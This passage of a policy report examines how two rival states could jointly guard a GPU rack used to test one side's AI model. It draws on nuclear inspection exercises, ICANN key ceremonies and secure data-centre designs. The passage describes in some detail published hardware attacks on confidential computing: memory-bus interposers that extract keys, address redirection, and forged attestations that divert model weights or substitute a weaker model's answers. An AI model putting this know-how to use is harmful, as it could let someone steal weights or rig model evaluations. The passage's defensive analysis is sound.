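Calling every object real would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Inspectors at the lowest level of access did worse, because they rejected some real weapons and accepted almost all the fakes. The agency thought many of these answers were guesses. Inspectors accepted so many fakes partly because their instructions required them to call an object real unless they could give a reason for doubting it.

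Secrets leaked in ways the hosts might easily have overlooked. Inspectors could measure an antenna on the outside of one weapon, and its length revealed the frequency of the radar that triggered it. They worked out the dimensions of nuclear components from empty shipping containers, which were not classified on their own. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample from a work area that staff had cleaned only to the normal standard.

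The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built site could reduce the number of items exposed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one, but inspectors would still have had little reason to believe that the weapons were real. At the highest level, even this site would have exposed 59 items. A host would therefore struggle to both protect its secrets and convince inspectors by adjusting how much they saw.

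Increasing the size of the teams helped less than giving them more access. Four-person teams were right 73 per cent of the time and two-person teams 63 per cent, but the agency judged that team size was unimportant for telling real weapons from fakes. The test had only four teams of each size, so it could have missed a modest benefit from larger teams.

The laboratory results are more worrying for shared AI hardware. After workers dismantled the weapons, inspectors checked samples of the uranium and plutonium in the host's laboratories. The host tampered with 187 of the 504 steps in these analyses, and the inspectors correctly identified seven of these, or about 4 per cent.

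In one trick, the inspectors coated a filament with their sample and placed it in a mass spectrometer, which measures the proportions of different forms of uranium. The host then heated a different filament by remote control, so the instrument measured the host's material while the inspectors believed it was measuring theirs. In a separate exercise, the inspectors kept custody of their samples throughout, but this did not help them when the host controlled the instrument.

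Most of the successful detections came from faulty equipment or mistakes by laboratory staff. One technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a spectrometer part the night before. The hosts then briefed their technicians better. At the end, three professional laboratory scientists repeated the analyses. They worked more slowly than the officers and tried to list the places where someone could cheat, but they detected none of the 12 manipulations used against them.

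The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written soon after the fieldwork, the commission's staff had doubted that such a test would be of much value. The inspectors were Americans playing a part, and real Soviet specialists might have been more suspicious or better prepared. But the agency also considered the hosts' tricks relatively unsophisticated.

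In FT-34, one side was only an observer, even when its members handled the samples themselves. An AI rack could put B in a similar position. B learns how the model behaves only through the machine that runs it, so if A could secretly alter that machine, B would need some control over the hardware as well as custody of the weights.

### Seals and measurements that two sides can trust

Inspectors who can't stay beside an object can seal it and return later. In European Union countries without nuclear weapons, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both check the same civil nuclear material. Euratom does so under its founding treaty of 1957, and the IAEA under a separate agreement in force since 1977.

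In 1992 the two bodies agreed to reduce duplicated work. They share equipment, and one inspector can sometimes do a job for both. They may each put a seal on the same container or use a common seal that both can check. Each body must still reach its own conclusion about whether any material is missing.

With two separate seals, a plant operator has to defeat both to open a container secretly, and an inspector from one body can't open it without leaving evidence for the other. However, both bodies are only watching a third party, the operator, and neither can physically prevent the container from being opened. A skilled attacker may also defeat a seal without leaving an obvious trace.

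Euratom and the IAEA can share equipment because they want much the same thing. Neither is trying to steal the uranium, and each can usually trust the other's inspectors to do the job honestly. Rival states would have good reason to use their own seals and inspect them separately. If one state supplied the only seal on a rack, the other would have to worry that the supplier had kept an identical spare.

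From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could follow a warhead through dismantlement without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they reversed their real roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain sending the inspectors. They used a radioactive cobalt source in place of the warhead so that a mistake could not reveal a real design.

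The inspectors used seals and direct observation to keep track of the object, while the host controlled where they went and what they brought. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, concentrated on this kind of managed access. The host could refuse requests, and the inspectors could refuse to confirm the dismantlement. But the inspectors could not physically stop the host, so they had less power than the holder of either key to a Thor missile.

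The two countries also developed an information barrier together, a device that takes a detailed radiation measurement but shows the inspectors only a simple result, such as a green or red light. It could ease the trade-off that FT-34 exposed, because the inspectors can use sensitive data without seeing it.

Both sides have to trust the device. The inspectors need to know that the host hasn't rigged the light, and the host needs to know that the device isn't storing or transmitting the measurement. Designing it together lets both sides examine the plans, but they still have to check that the finished device matches them. Arms control researchers often propose building several identical copies and letting the inspectors choose one at random to use and another to take apart. The host would keep the used one, in case it still held secret data.

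The British and Norwegian exercises are evidence that two governments can design and rehearse such procedures together. But the two countries are allies and used a harmless substitute, so the exercises are much weaker evidence of whether the procedures would work against a determined attempt to cheat.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Treaty escorts mainly protect the host. At Votkinsk, the Soviets had a factory to protect, while the American inspectors had little of comparable value there to steal. Each person therefore had a fairly clear job. The inspectors tried to find out what the treaty entitled them to know about the factory, and the Soviet escorts made sure they learned no more than that.

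On A and B's rack, the same machine would hold A's weights and B's questions, so a mixed pair of technicians would have to protect both. When B's technician wanted to examine a circuit board, A's would act as the escort and make sure that nobody could copy the weights. When A's technician replaced a failed part, B's would have to protect the questions and make sure that the new part could not change the answers. Neither could do this just by following the other and writing a report.

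The mixed pair would also need the ability to stop an action before it caused harm, which the inspectors at Votkinsk lacked. The Thor keys gave both governments that ability, but the two were allies and the keys controlled only a launch. None of these arrangements gave two rivals a physical veto over access to the same object. Rules for a shared rack would therefore have to give each side a veto, as the Thor keys did, and assume that the two sides distrust each other, as they did at Votkinsk. The rules would also have to cover repairs and inspections as well as the test.

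## How would the rules work at a rack running a rival's model?

No government has published rules for a rack that two rival states guard together. But one can infer a possible procedure from nuclear custody, treaty inspections, a civilian system for guarding internet keys and recent designs for secure data centres. Some of these have long been used, but the combination is untested.

Suppose A and B's rack is a current type with 72 graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs sit in 18 trays, flat metal drawers that each hold four GPUs as well as ordinary processors, drives and network ports. If a GPU fails permanently, a technician normally swaps the whole tray.

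### Zones, locks and people

The model procedure divides the site into four zones, each inside the one before.

| Zone | Who may enter | What controls entry |
|---|---|---|
| Site: the building and its grounds | The host's staff, and people on a list that A and B have both approved | The host's fence and guards |
| Room: the hall with power and cooling equipment | The host's engineers, each with an escort from A and one from B | A door that records every entry, and separate cameras for A and B |
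| Cage: a mesh enclosure around the rack | A mixed pair, for a task that both states have approved | One lock from each state |
| Rack: the cabinet holding the trays | The same pair, with only one of them touching the hardware | A second lock and a seal from each state |

The cage should leave some empty space around the rack. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping such a unit at least a few feet from other data-centre hardware, which makes it harder for nearby equipment to pick up signals that leak from it. The space also gives the cameras a clear view of every side.

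The cage and the rack have separate locks because some jobs, such as mending a coolant pipe, need access to the cage but not the rack. Each state supplies its own locks and gives keys to several of its people. The building staff get no keys, even if they work for A or B.

Inside the cage, one member of the pair works and the other watches. The written procedure for each task specifies which state's technician does which. As under the nuclear rules, both must understand the task. Either can call a stop, and both then move back from the rack until the two states agree to continue. A stop can't undo what a technician has already done, which is a good reason to remove the secrets before anyone opens the rack.

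A and B buy several spare trays together before the first test, seal them, and keep them in a cabinet with two locks. When the rack needs a spare, A and B draw one at random, and specialists can take another apart, as in the proposals for information barriers. This makes it harder to get a sabotaged tray into the rack, but it gives limited assurance about the tray that goes in. Harack and colleagues write that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. A random draw also doesn't help if someone has sabotaged the whole batch.

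A fixed set of tools stays in the cage, and the pair counts them before and after each job. Phones and other personal electronics stay outside. Both states must consent before anything leaves the site, even a broken part.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports much of this record-keeping. He assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves a data centre and of the devices they handle inside, with random inspections of some equipment. For A and B, the pair could sign two originals of the log after each visit, as the inspectors at Votkinsk did with their monthly reports, and each state could keep its own video.

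In ordinary data centres where several companies rent space, by contrast, workers swap servers constantly, and many of the workers are local contractors on short-term jobs, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law.

### The internet's root keys

The domain name system, a civilian system, has used a form of dual control over computing hardware since 2010. It converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A cryptographic key at the top of the system, the root key, lets computers check that the system's answers are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps this key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it.

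APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a participant's account, describes the ceremony ICANN holds every three months at one of two American sites to use the key. One safe contains a laptop and two of the modules. Another contains deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the modules. Different people control access to each element, and outside volunteers called trusted community representatives hold the keys to the boxes. Any three of the seven cards can activate a module.

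*DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) describes a ceremony in which everyone present checks each step and ICANN streams the event live. After a few hours, the participants separate the pieces, seal them and return them to the safes. The equipment therefore spends nearly all its time locked away and unattended.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff were replacing old locks during routine maintenance when the lock on the second safe failed and they could not open it. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), a notice from the part of ICANN that manages the root, said the fault did not endanger the material inside.

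ICANN considered moving the ceremony to Culpeper, Virginia, where it had a complete replica of the facility, according to *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020). Instead, a locksmith drilled into the safe. APNIC's participant recalls that ICANN expected the drilling to take a few hours, but it took two days. On 15 February, Davies (2020), who ran IANA, announced that the safe was open and workers were fitting a new lock. The ceremony went ahead that evening because three of the representatives had been able to stay.

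Then the coronavirus pandemic made travel difficult. In March, Davies proposed options that included having representatives send in their keys or drilling open their deposit boxes. Myasoedov replied on a public mailing list that using the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. For the April ceremony, four representatives sent their keys to ICANN staff, who acted in their place, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*.

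The drilled safe shows that whoever controls the building can get past a lock, given time and a locksmith. ICANN's drilling was legitimate and announced, so the participants had grounds to keep trusting the contents. The pandemic strained the principle of separate control more, because employees of the organisation running the site then held the outsiders' keys as well.

A and B could not lend each other keys in the same way without giving up dual control, so their rack would have to stay shut if a border closed or the host refused a visa. They also couldn't copy the rule that any three of seven cards are enough, since one state might collect three. Each opening would need someone from A and someone from B, so either state could block it by staying away.

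The ceremonies are good evidence that people can maintain separate control of computing hardware for years. They are weaker evidence that hostile states could do the same, because the representatives want the internet to work and ICANN does not share its safe room with a rival intelligence service. The modules are also small and built to resist tampering, unlike a rack of 72 GPUs.

### A staffed room or a locked one

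While a test is running, A and B could keep a mixed pair beside the rack day and night, or lock the room and leave it empty until the test ends.

Nuclear technicians generally have to handle an open weapon to maintain it, but a computer can run unattended. After A has sent the weights and B the questions, the rack can run a test for days with nobody in the room. The decrypted weights are most exposed during those days, and keeping everyone out removes the physical access that a two-person rule is meant to police.

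RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities that depend on similar restrictions to protect trained models from the most capable states while the models answer questions. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. Operators would also have to accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND thinks such centres could be built with proven technology, but it still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so its case rests on engineering analysis rather than an operating site.

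Comer (of RAND) and Young arrived at much the same choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the losses a data centre must avoid, then removed every step and feature it could do without. In their design, the centre runs intermittently, tolerates delays, allows few physical objects in and has as few people on site as possible.

RAND acknowledges that the design's restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. The restrictions would be less of a problem for A and B, who want to run an agreed list of tests and can wait a week for the results. But they would rule out some tests. For example, B couldn't watch the model use the live internet and would have to build an imitation of it inside the rack.

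RAND's design and Comer and Young's both protect a model against outsiders. Neither covers a site where a co-owner is the likely thief, so A and B would have to add the double locks and mixed pairs themselves.

Staffing the room helps because people can notice things nobody thought to fit a sensor for, such as a burning smell or the sound of drilling behind a wall. They are also harder to fool than a camera, whose feed could be replaced with an old recording. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check, but says both the technology and the standards need more work.

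Cameras pose another problem because pictures of the rack have to leave the room, and the connection that carries them might also carry secrets. Cankaya's sensors avoid some of this risk because they send only an alarm, and only when they detect a violation. A and B could use such sensors on the rack and point their cameras at the cage door and walls.

On balance, the locked room looks better for the test itself. It keeps both states' technicians away from the live weights for almost the whole test and puts the guards outside the door, where a dishonest one can do less harm.

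### How many people it takes

A week has 168 hours. If each person works 35 of them, keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 ÷ 35 = 4.8 people. Keeping a mixed pair on duty takes 9.6, so the two states need about ten people between them before allowing for leave and training. They need twelve if each person is away for a fifth of their working time.

In a staffed room, all of these people would have to know the hardware well enough to spot sabotage, even on a night shift. That would mean keeping many specialists in a foreign building, possibly for years.

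Even with a locked room, A and B would probably still need about ten people for the watch. Each state would want someone outside to watch its cameras and respond to alarms, because the host could break in through the wall. The rack also needs guarding between tests, when someone could alter it in preparation for the next one. Cankaya doubts that seals and similar devices will soon give full assurance against a highly capable state, and therefore assumes continuous physical monitoring.

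These guards could have less technical training, however, since their job is to keep people out. The specialists would be needed only when the pair opens the cage. Two specialists from each state would cover illness, bringing the total to around 14. A week-long test with four hours of joint work at each end would take 16 hours of specialists' time, compared with 336 hours for a pair who stayed in the room throughout.

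### How often a tray would fail

The locked room works only if the rack can usually finish a test without repairs. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often develop faults and that the operator may want to replace faulty chips quickly.

The best-known public count comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models. During 54 days on as many as 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed about 78 per cent of these, or roughly 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Scaling this down to one rack gives:

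- 16,384 GPUs × 54 days = 884,736 GPU-days;
- 327 interruptions ÷ 884,736 GPU-days = 0.00037 per GPU per day;
- 0.00037 × 72 GPUs = about 0.027 per rack per day, or one every 38 days.

A rack running all year would therefore have about ten hardware interruptions. A one-week test would have an average of 0.19, so roughly one test in six would have at least one.

A Meta study published after the Llama report, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, points to a similar range. It reported about 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one cluster and 2.3 in another, with eight GPUs in each server. A and B's rack has as many GPUs as nine of these servers, so it would have about 21 failures a year at the first cluster's rate and eight at the second's. The study covers an older chip, the A100.

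These figures count faults, not physical replacements. Many faults disappear after a restart, and others come from a loose cable or a part outside the GPU trays. The pair would make two or three swaps a year if a quarter of the ten yearly faults required a new tray, and ten if all of them did. A rack that ran tests for only ten weeks a year would have about two faults in that time and perhaps no swaps.

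The estimate could be wrong by a large factor. Training works the chips hard for weeks, which may wear them out faster than a short test. But a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs has more shared parts than nine separate servers, so a single leak or bad connection could stop the whole rack.

The states could still avoid many repairs during a test. Harack and colleagues discuss sealed data centres whose owners plan for some failures and install enough spare capacity to keep running. If A's model needed only 16 of the 18 trays, two could fail before anyone had to open the rack.

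### Replacing one tray

Suppose a tray fails on the third day of a week-long test, and the model can't run on the trays that remain. Under the model procedure, the replacement would go as follows:

1. **Both states see the alarm.** The rack's management system reports that tray 11 has stopped responding. The technicians stay outside while A and B read the same fault record and agree that a restart hasn't fixed it.
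2. **The rack gives up its secrets.** It saves the results so far in an encrypted file that neither state can open alone. It then erases the weights and the questions from the working trays and destroys the keys to any encrypted copies on its drives. Finally, the host's engineer cuts the power from outside the cage.
3. **The pair enters.** Each technician checks both states' seals against photographs from the last visit and opens their own state's lock on the cage. They count the tools and then open the rack in the same way.
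4. **They choose a spare.** The pair opens the parts cabinet, draws one tray by lot and compares its serial number with the jointly approved list.
5. **A's technician removes tray 11.** B's technician reads out each step and watches A's hands as A unplugs the cables and slides the tray out. A tray may be too heavy for one person to lift safely, so the cage needs a lifting table. If B's technician has to take one end, nobody is watching properly.
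6. **They put the old tray in a box with a seal from each state.** A dead tray can't confirm that it has erased itself, so the states treat it as if it still held secrets. It goes into the locked store and later to a shredder on site, with both states present. Neither state sends it back to the manufacturer, even if that means losing the warranty.
7. **A's technician fits the spare.** Both technicians photograph the connections, close the rack and cage, and fit new seals. They sign the two logs and leave.
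8. **The states check the rack again.** The rack produces a new attestation, and both states check that the only change is the one they approved. They then run a small public model on questions with known answers. The outputs should agree closely with those from before the repair, though even honest hardware may not reproduce AI computations exactly.
9. **The test resumes.** A sends the weights again, and B sends the questions that remain.

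The whole job might take a day, most of it spent on checks and approvals. In a commercial data centre, a technician might pull the tray while the rest of the rack kept running. A and B lose time by shutting everything down, but doing so leaves no readable weights or questions in the working trays during the repair.

Someone could still hide a device in the new tray, or in the rack while it is open, that acts only after the secrets return. Harack and colleagues propose that an inspector from the state doing the checking should oversee such repairs. They also list the cost of having inspectors present for all hardware work as a topic for further research.

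### Fire and injury

A rule that delayed firefighters would be dangerous, and people would probably abandon it at the first alarm. Doors must open from the inside without a key, and rescuers must be able to enter without waiting for A and B. The two states can still agree beforehand on what happens to the hardware in an emergency.

Because the room is empty during a test, the rack can respond to smoke by erasing its secrets, shutting down and releasing a fire-suppressing gas without endangering anyone. If firefighters then need to enter, someone from each state follows them as closely as safety allows.

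An injury is most likely during a repair. If B's technician collapses, A's technician should call for help and stay with the patient, even though that means being alone with an open rack. Nobody has broken a rule or needs to prove good faith. But A has had access to the rack without a competent witness from B, so both states treat it as suspect. They inspect it again and replace any part they can't clear before they put another secret in it.

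This consequence has to follow automatically. If it depended on showing that an emergency was fake, a host could set off the fire alarm, send in its own people and then argue about the evidence for months. Cankaya describes a similar problem with technical alarms, which may come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms, so that cheaters can't easily pass one off as a malfunction and honest faults don't wreck the agreement.

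### When the host uses force

Locks from both states stop someone from entering quietly or by mistake, but they can't stop a government that sends soldiers with cutting tools. A and B could give the site its own guards and treat it much like an embassy, but Harack and colleagues point out that the host could still seize it by force. The host also decides which people and equipment reach the building, so it can put pressure on the site without using force.

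The host's potential gain depends on who it is. If B hosts the test, it could seize A's weights, which it may want badly. If A hosts, it already has the weights, but it could take B's questions or stop a test that was going poorly. A third state would have less use for some of the secrets, but it might sell them or give in to pressure from a stronger neighbour.

Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device in the facility that can hold data, without asking the other. At A and B's rack, each state could have a switch that erases the working memory, destroys the storage keys and cuts the power. Sensors in the walls and the cage could trigger the same sequence if someone broke through.

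A fast wipe makes seizure much less rewarding, because the soldiers would reach a rack with no usable model in it. The two states would lose relatively little, since A has brought only a copy of its weights and B has the questions at home. Erasing the data is a more sensible default than destroying the hardware, which would give more certainty that nothing remained but would also ruin a rack worth millions of dollars and could hurt anyone nearby.

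The wipe has to finish before the attacker can interfere with it. A host that plans ahead might cut the cable to the wipe switch or detain its operator, so the rack should also erase itself when it loses contact with either state's control post. An ordinary cable fault could then end a test. If a state could trigger the wipe from its own capital, it wouldn't need a person on site, but hackers would have a new connection to attack. Wiping the rack also wouldn't erase copies that someone had already made elsewhere.

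Either state could also abuse the switch. A might see that its model was failing and wipe the rack before the result was final. B might wipe it repeatedly to delay the release of a rival's product. A wipe could erase evidence of tampering along with the secrets, so the logs and attestation records should be on separate equipment that the switch doesn't wipe.

The agreement could reduce both temptations by specifying in advance how to treat an unfinished test. If A wipes the rack, the model has not passed, and A can't release it until a new test is complete. If B wipes the rack without showing a real threat, A gets a prompt retest, and after a second such wipe A may release the model without B's result.

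## Which physical attacks do the rules stop, and which do they miss?

Locks and a mixed pair can stop attacks that require someone to touch the rack. Researchers have published several of these, along with others that a thief could carry out from the next room or from another country. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory attacks on servers the researchers controlled. The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail, the best known of these attacks, outside the lab. This is weak reassurance for A and B, because an intelligence service that had used it would have kept it secret.

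### Listening to encrypted memory

Three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot. In two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, the interposer only records the data passing through. That data is already encrypted, so the interposer captures only ciphertext.

TEE.fail can still extract secrets because the encryption is deterministic. When the processor writes the same value to the same address under the same key, it produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore tell when a value repeats at an address, even without being able to read it.

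Suppose a program holds a secret six-digit number. It fills a table with ten entries, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and then looks up the entry for each digit of the secret. An observer who knows the order in which the program fills the table can note which ciphertext belongs to which digit. When the program later reads the table, the observer can match each ciphertext to its digit and recover the number. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster by the attack's developers, describes using this idea on the calculation that signs an Intel attestation and recovering the signing key by observing a single signing operation.

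Intel's earlier protection for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, replacing it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, and Intel has indicated that no update can repair the encryption engine in current processors. In *TEE Anchor*, a paper from a Japanese confidential-computing company, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

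Equipment for spying on the memory bus used to be expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) presented Membuster, an attack that read the unencrypted addresses sent to memory and inferred how a protected program was using memory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup, but built theirs from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000.

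WireTap, which works on older DDR4 memory, also cost less than $1,000. Its developers extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes once the interposer was in place, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. TEE.fail works on newer DDR5 memory. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, repeats a press figure of three minutes for this attack. That figure can hardly include the time needed to build the device.

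The attack needs a compromised operating system because the interposer could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels. Chuang and colleagues altered the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. A and B therefore have a second chance to stop the attack. If neither state can change the rack's operating system alone, a technician who fits an interposer still needs a software flaw or an accomplice to use it this way.

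The attack extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server. On AMD's newest generation at the time, it extracted signing keys from a program running inside the protected area. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but the interposer reads the same data from the wires.

AMD and Intel both continued to exclude physical attacks after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position. Programmers can add random data to what they store so that equal values no longer produce equal ciphertext, but The Hacker News reports that such software measures are likely to be expensive.

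These experiments used servers with Intel or AMD processors and plug-in memory modules. Some racks with 72 GPUs use a different type of processor with memory soldered to the board, so the published devices would not fit. That would make an attack harder, but A and B would be unwise to rely on it without testing it.

### Sending memory requests to the wrong place

BadRAM, from 2024, used an altered memory module and about $10 of equipment to break AMD's protection, according to SecurityWeek. The module reports a false size to the processor at start-up. Two addresses then lead to the same physical location, and an attacker can reach protected data through the second one. The alteration is in stored data, so the module looks normal from the outside.

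Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM, the third interposer attack of 2025, gets around them by behaving normally while the machine starts and passes its checks. The attacker later flips a switch that makes the interposer redirect protected addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an old copy. On Intel's system, the researchers could read and write protected memory at will.

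The device cost less than 50 euros and works on servers with DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work, says the attack needs limited physical access to the motherboard and can leave no trace. It says someone might get that access through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance, for example. "No trace" probably refers to the machine's records, because the interposer stays in the server until someone removes it.

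Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommended an integrity mode on newer processors, which can add protection against redirected addresses. Intel lists two generations of processor with this mode as affected by TEE.fail, so the mode is not a defence against an interposer that only reads memory traffic.

All these attacks require someone to first open a tray and fit or replace something beside the memory. A competent pair can stop that by keeping out unapproved parts and comparing every module with the approved configuration, provided the second person would recognise the device. The attestation that A and B request after a repair is a poor substitute for this inspection, because an interposer that only reads memory traffic doesn't change the software that the attestation measures, and Battering RAM can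 stay inactive until the check ends.

### Induced faults, debug ports and removed memory

AMD's processors contain a smaller security processor that starts the machine and signs its attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers disturbed the security processor's voltage or timing at a precise moment during start-up. This made it skip the check on its own firmware (its built-in software), so the researchers could load a malicious version. AMD's exclusion of physical attacks covers this one too.

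An attacker would have to connect equipment to the circuit board in A and B's rack and probably restart the machine many times to get the timing right. The pair can prevent the connection, and both states would see the restarts. A fault might leave no mark on the board, so the states should treat the tray as suspect after any unexplained restart with the cage open.

Debug ports, which engineers use to inspect or control a chip while developing or repairing it, pose a similar problem. Someone who can open one on a finished server may be able to get past the server's normal protections. Manufacturers usually disable or lock the most powerful ports before sale. A pair can stop anyone from plugging in a cable, but they can't tell by looking whether a port is electronically locked. The states' specialists would need to test a sample board to find out.

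Many servers also have a management controller, a small computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or replace its firmware over a network. Its network cable would bypass the cage, so A and B would have to disconnect it or put it under the same joint control as the rack.

Memory chips can keep their contents for a short time after losing power, and for longer if they are cold, so a thief might pull out a module and read it elsewhere. Memory encryption protects against this better than against an interposer. The processor loses the key when the power goes off, so the thief gets ciphertext. Red Hot Cyber's *With 50 dollars and physical access to the server, the Cloud goes* (2025) lists interrupted power among the threats that memory encryption is meant to handle, and Wilke's (2025) dissertation on systems with encrypted memory describes the encryption as their defence against physical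 attacks.

GPUs usually have their memory in the same package as the chip, so a thief would more likely have to take the whole tray. A missing tray is hard to overlook, and under the repair procedure the rack erases its secrets before anyone removes a tray.

A swapped part is harder to notice than a missing one. Someone could replace an approved processor with another of the same model and copy the serial number onto its label. The pair can prevent the swap during a repair, but if they fail, the new processor will still produce a valid attestation because it is a genuine part from the manufacturer. Attestation normally confirms that a genuine machine is running the approved software, but not which machine it is.

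### An attestation from the wrong machine

The rules miss an attack that uses a stolen attestation key, because the attacker doesn't have to touch the guarded rack. Suppose B hosts the test. Its intelligence service buys a server with the right type of processor and spends months extracting its attestation key in a laboratory. On the day of the test, the seals on the guarded rack are intact and the mixed pair is at its post, but B's network equipment diverts A's connection to an unguarded computer in the basement. That computer sends an attestation signed with the stolen key. A checks the signature, finds the approved software listed and sends the weights to that computer.

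Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the central step by showing that one extracted Intel key let them sign attestations that any software was running under protection, even on a computer with no protection. The Hacker News quotes them as saying that an attacker could then read a user's data and return incorrect output. If A hosted the test, it could send B's questions to a weaker model and return that model's harmless answers.

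The stolen key belongs to an Intel processor, but it also undermines Nvidia's GPU protection. Before sending secrets, a user wants proof that the GPU is in its protected mode and that the software controlling it is in a protected area on the main processor. The processor's attestation provides the second proof. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers as explaining that Nvidia's system relies on this protected area as its trust anchor. If an attacker can forge the processor's attestation, the GPU's own attestation no longer shows where the user's data is going.

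Chuang and colleagues took a genuine Nvidia attestation from one computer and presented it as if it came from another, without needing to open the GPU or steal its keys. They passed the GPU check while running two unprotected applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model.

Protecting the attestation key would not stop every interposer attack. In another experiment, Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to take a private key directly from a protected blockchain program. The equivalent on A and B's rack would be the key that protects the weights while A sends them. But this attack requires an interposer in the machine that receives the secrets, so joint guarding would help against it.

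### Checking that the guarded machine is answering

Guarding a particular rack protects the test only if A and B can confirm that they are communicating with it. Sakurai proposes a way for an organisation to prove that a machine belongs to it. The method relies on the chip ID, an identifier unique to each processor that the manufacturer includes in signed data. The original design has one organisation vouching for its own machines, but A and B could adapt it:

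1. At installation, both states read the chip ID of every processor in the rack and check the manufacturer's signature on it.
2. Each state signs its own list of approved IDs and keeps the signing key at home.
3. Before every test, each state checks the usual attestation and then compares its chip ID with the list.
4. When the pair replaces a tray, both states remove the old IDs and add the new ones.

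Recording only the attestation keys would be less practical, because they change whenever the manufacturer updates the protected system. The manufacturer's certificates tie each new key to the same chip ID. An attestation forged with a key stolen from another server carries that server's ID, so it fails the comparison even though its signature is valid.

The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel systems, which is fast enough to be practical. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in emulation because production hardware was not yet available. The method covers main processors but not GPUs, so A and B would need a similar list for those.

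In a related scheme, AMD lets registered cloud companies use attestation keys tied to the company. Intel has Platform Ownership Endorsements, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines as signed statements that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. A third scheme, from the Proof of Cloud Alliance, is closer to what rivals need. Its members jointly maintain a public register that links chip IDs to physical locations, and they may witness an installation in person. They add machines by majority vote, which would require both to agree if only two states were members.

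Sakurai criticises the Alliance's procedure as more burdensome than letting one organisation vouch for its own machines. The extra burden is reasonable for A and B, because if only the host signed the list, the other state would be relying on the party most able to add a second machine.

None of these checks can help if someone stole the guarded machine's own key before installation, because the thief's other computer would then answer with the right ID. A user called Elod raised this problem on Intel's public forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, noting that a theft could happen months or years before installation, for example with second-hand processors. Elod asked whether an audit followed by locking up the machine would be enough, but the post shows no reply.

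Sakurai leaves it to the organisation that buys the machines to deal with such thefts, and suggests that, before putting a machine into use, the organisation reset any stored information that could help someone forge an attestation. The paper lists owner-resettable identifiers as future work. A and B could reduce the risk by buying new processors at random from a large stock and carrying them to the site under joint guard.

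Unlike remote cloud customers, A and B can stand beside the rack, so each could put its own encryption device inside the cage and connect it directly to the rack with a short, visible cable. The mixed pair could then trace the cable by hand before each test, which would make the connection much harder for the host to divert. Each state would have to inspect the other's device, though, because a device designed to send secrets to the rack could also leak them.

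### Where watching the rack does not help

**Parts altered before arrival.** Watching begins too late to catch a saboteur who changed a circuit board at the factory. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends comparing X-ray images of parts with those of a known good part and dismantling a random sample of devices. The chance that dismantling a sample reveals tampering depends heavily on how many parts the saboteur altered. Suppose A and B have 24 trays, including six spares, and dismantle four at random. If one tray contains a hidden device, they have a 4 in 24 chance of picking it, or about 17 per cent. If six do, the chance of finding at least one is about 71 per cent. Both figures assume that the specialists recognise the device when they open the tray.

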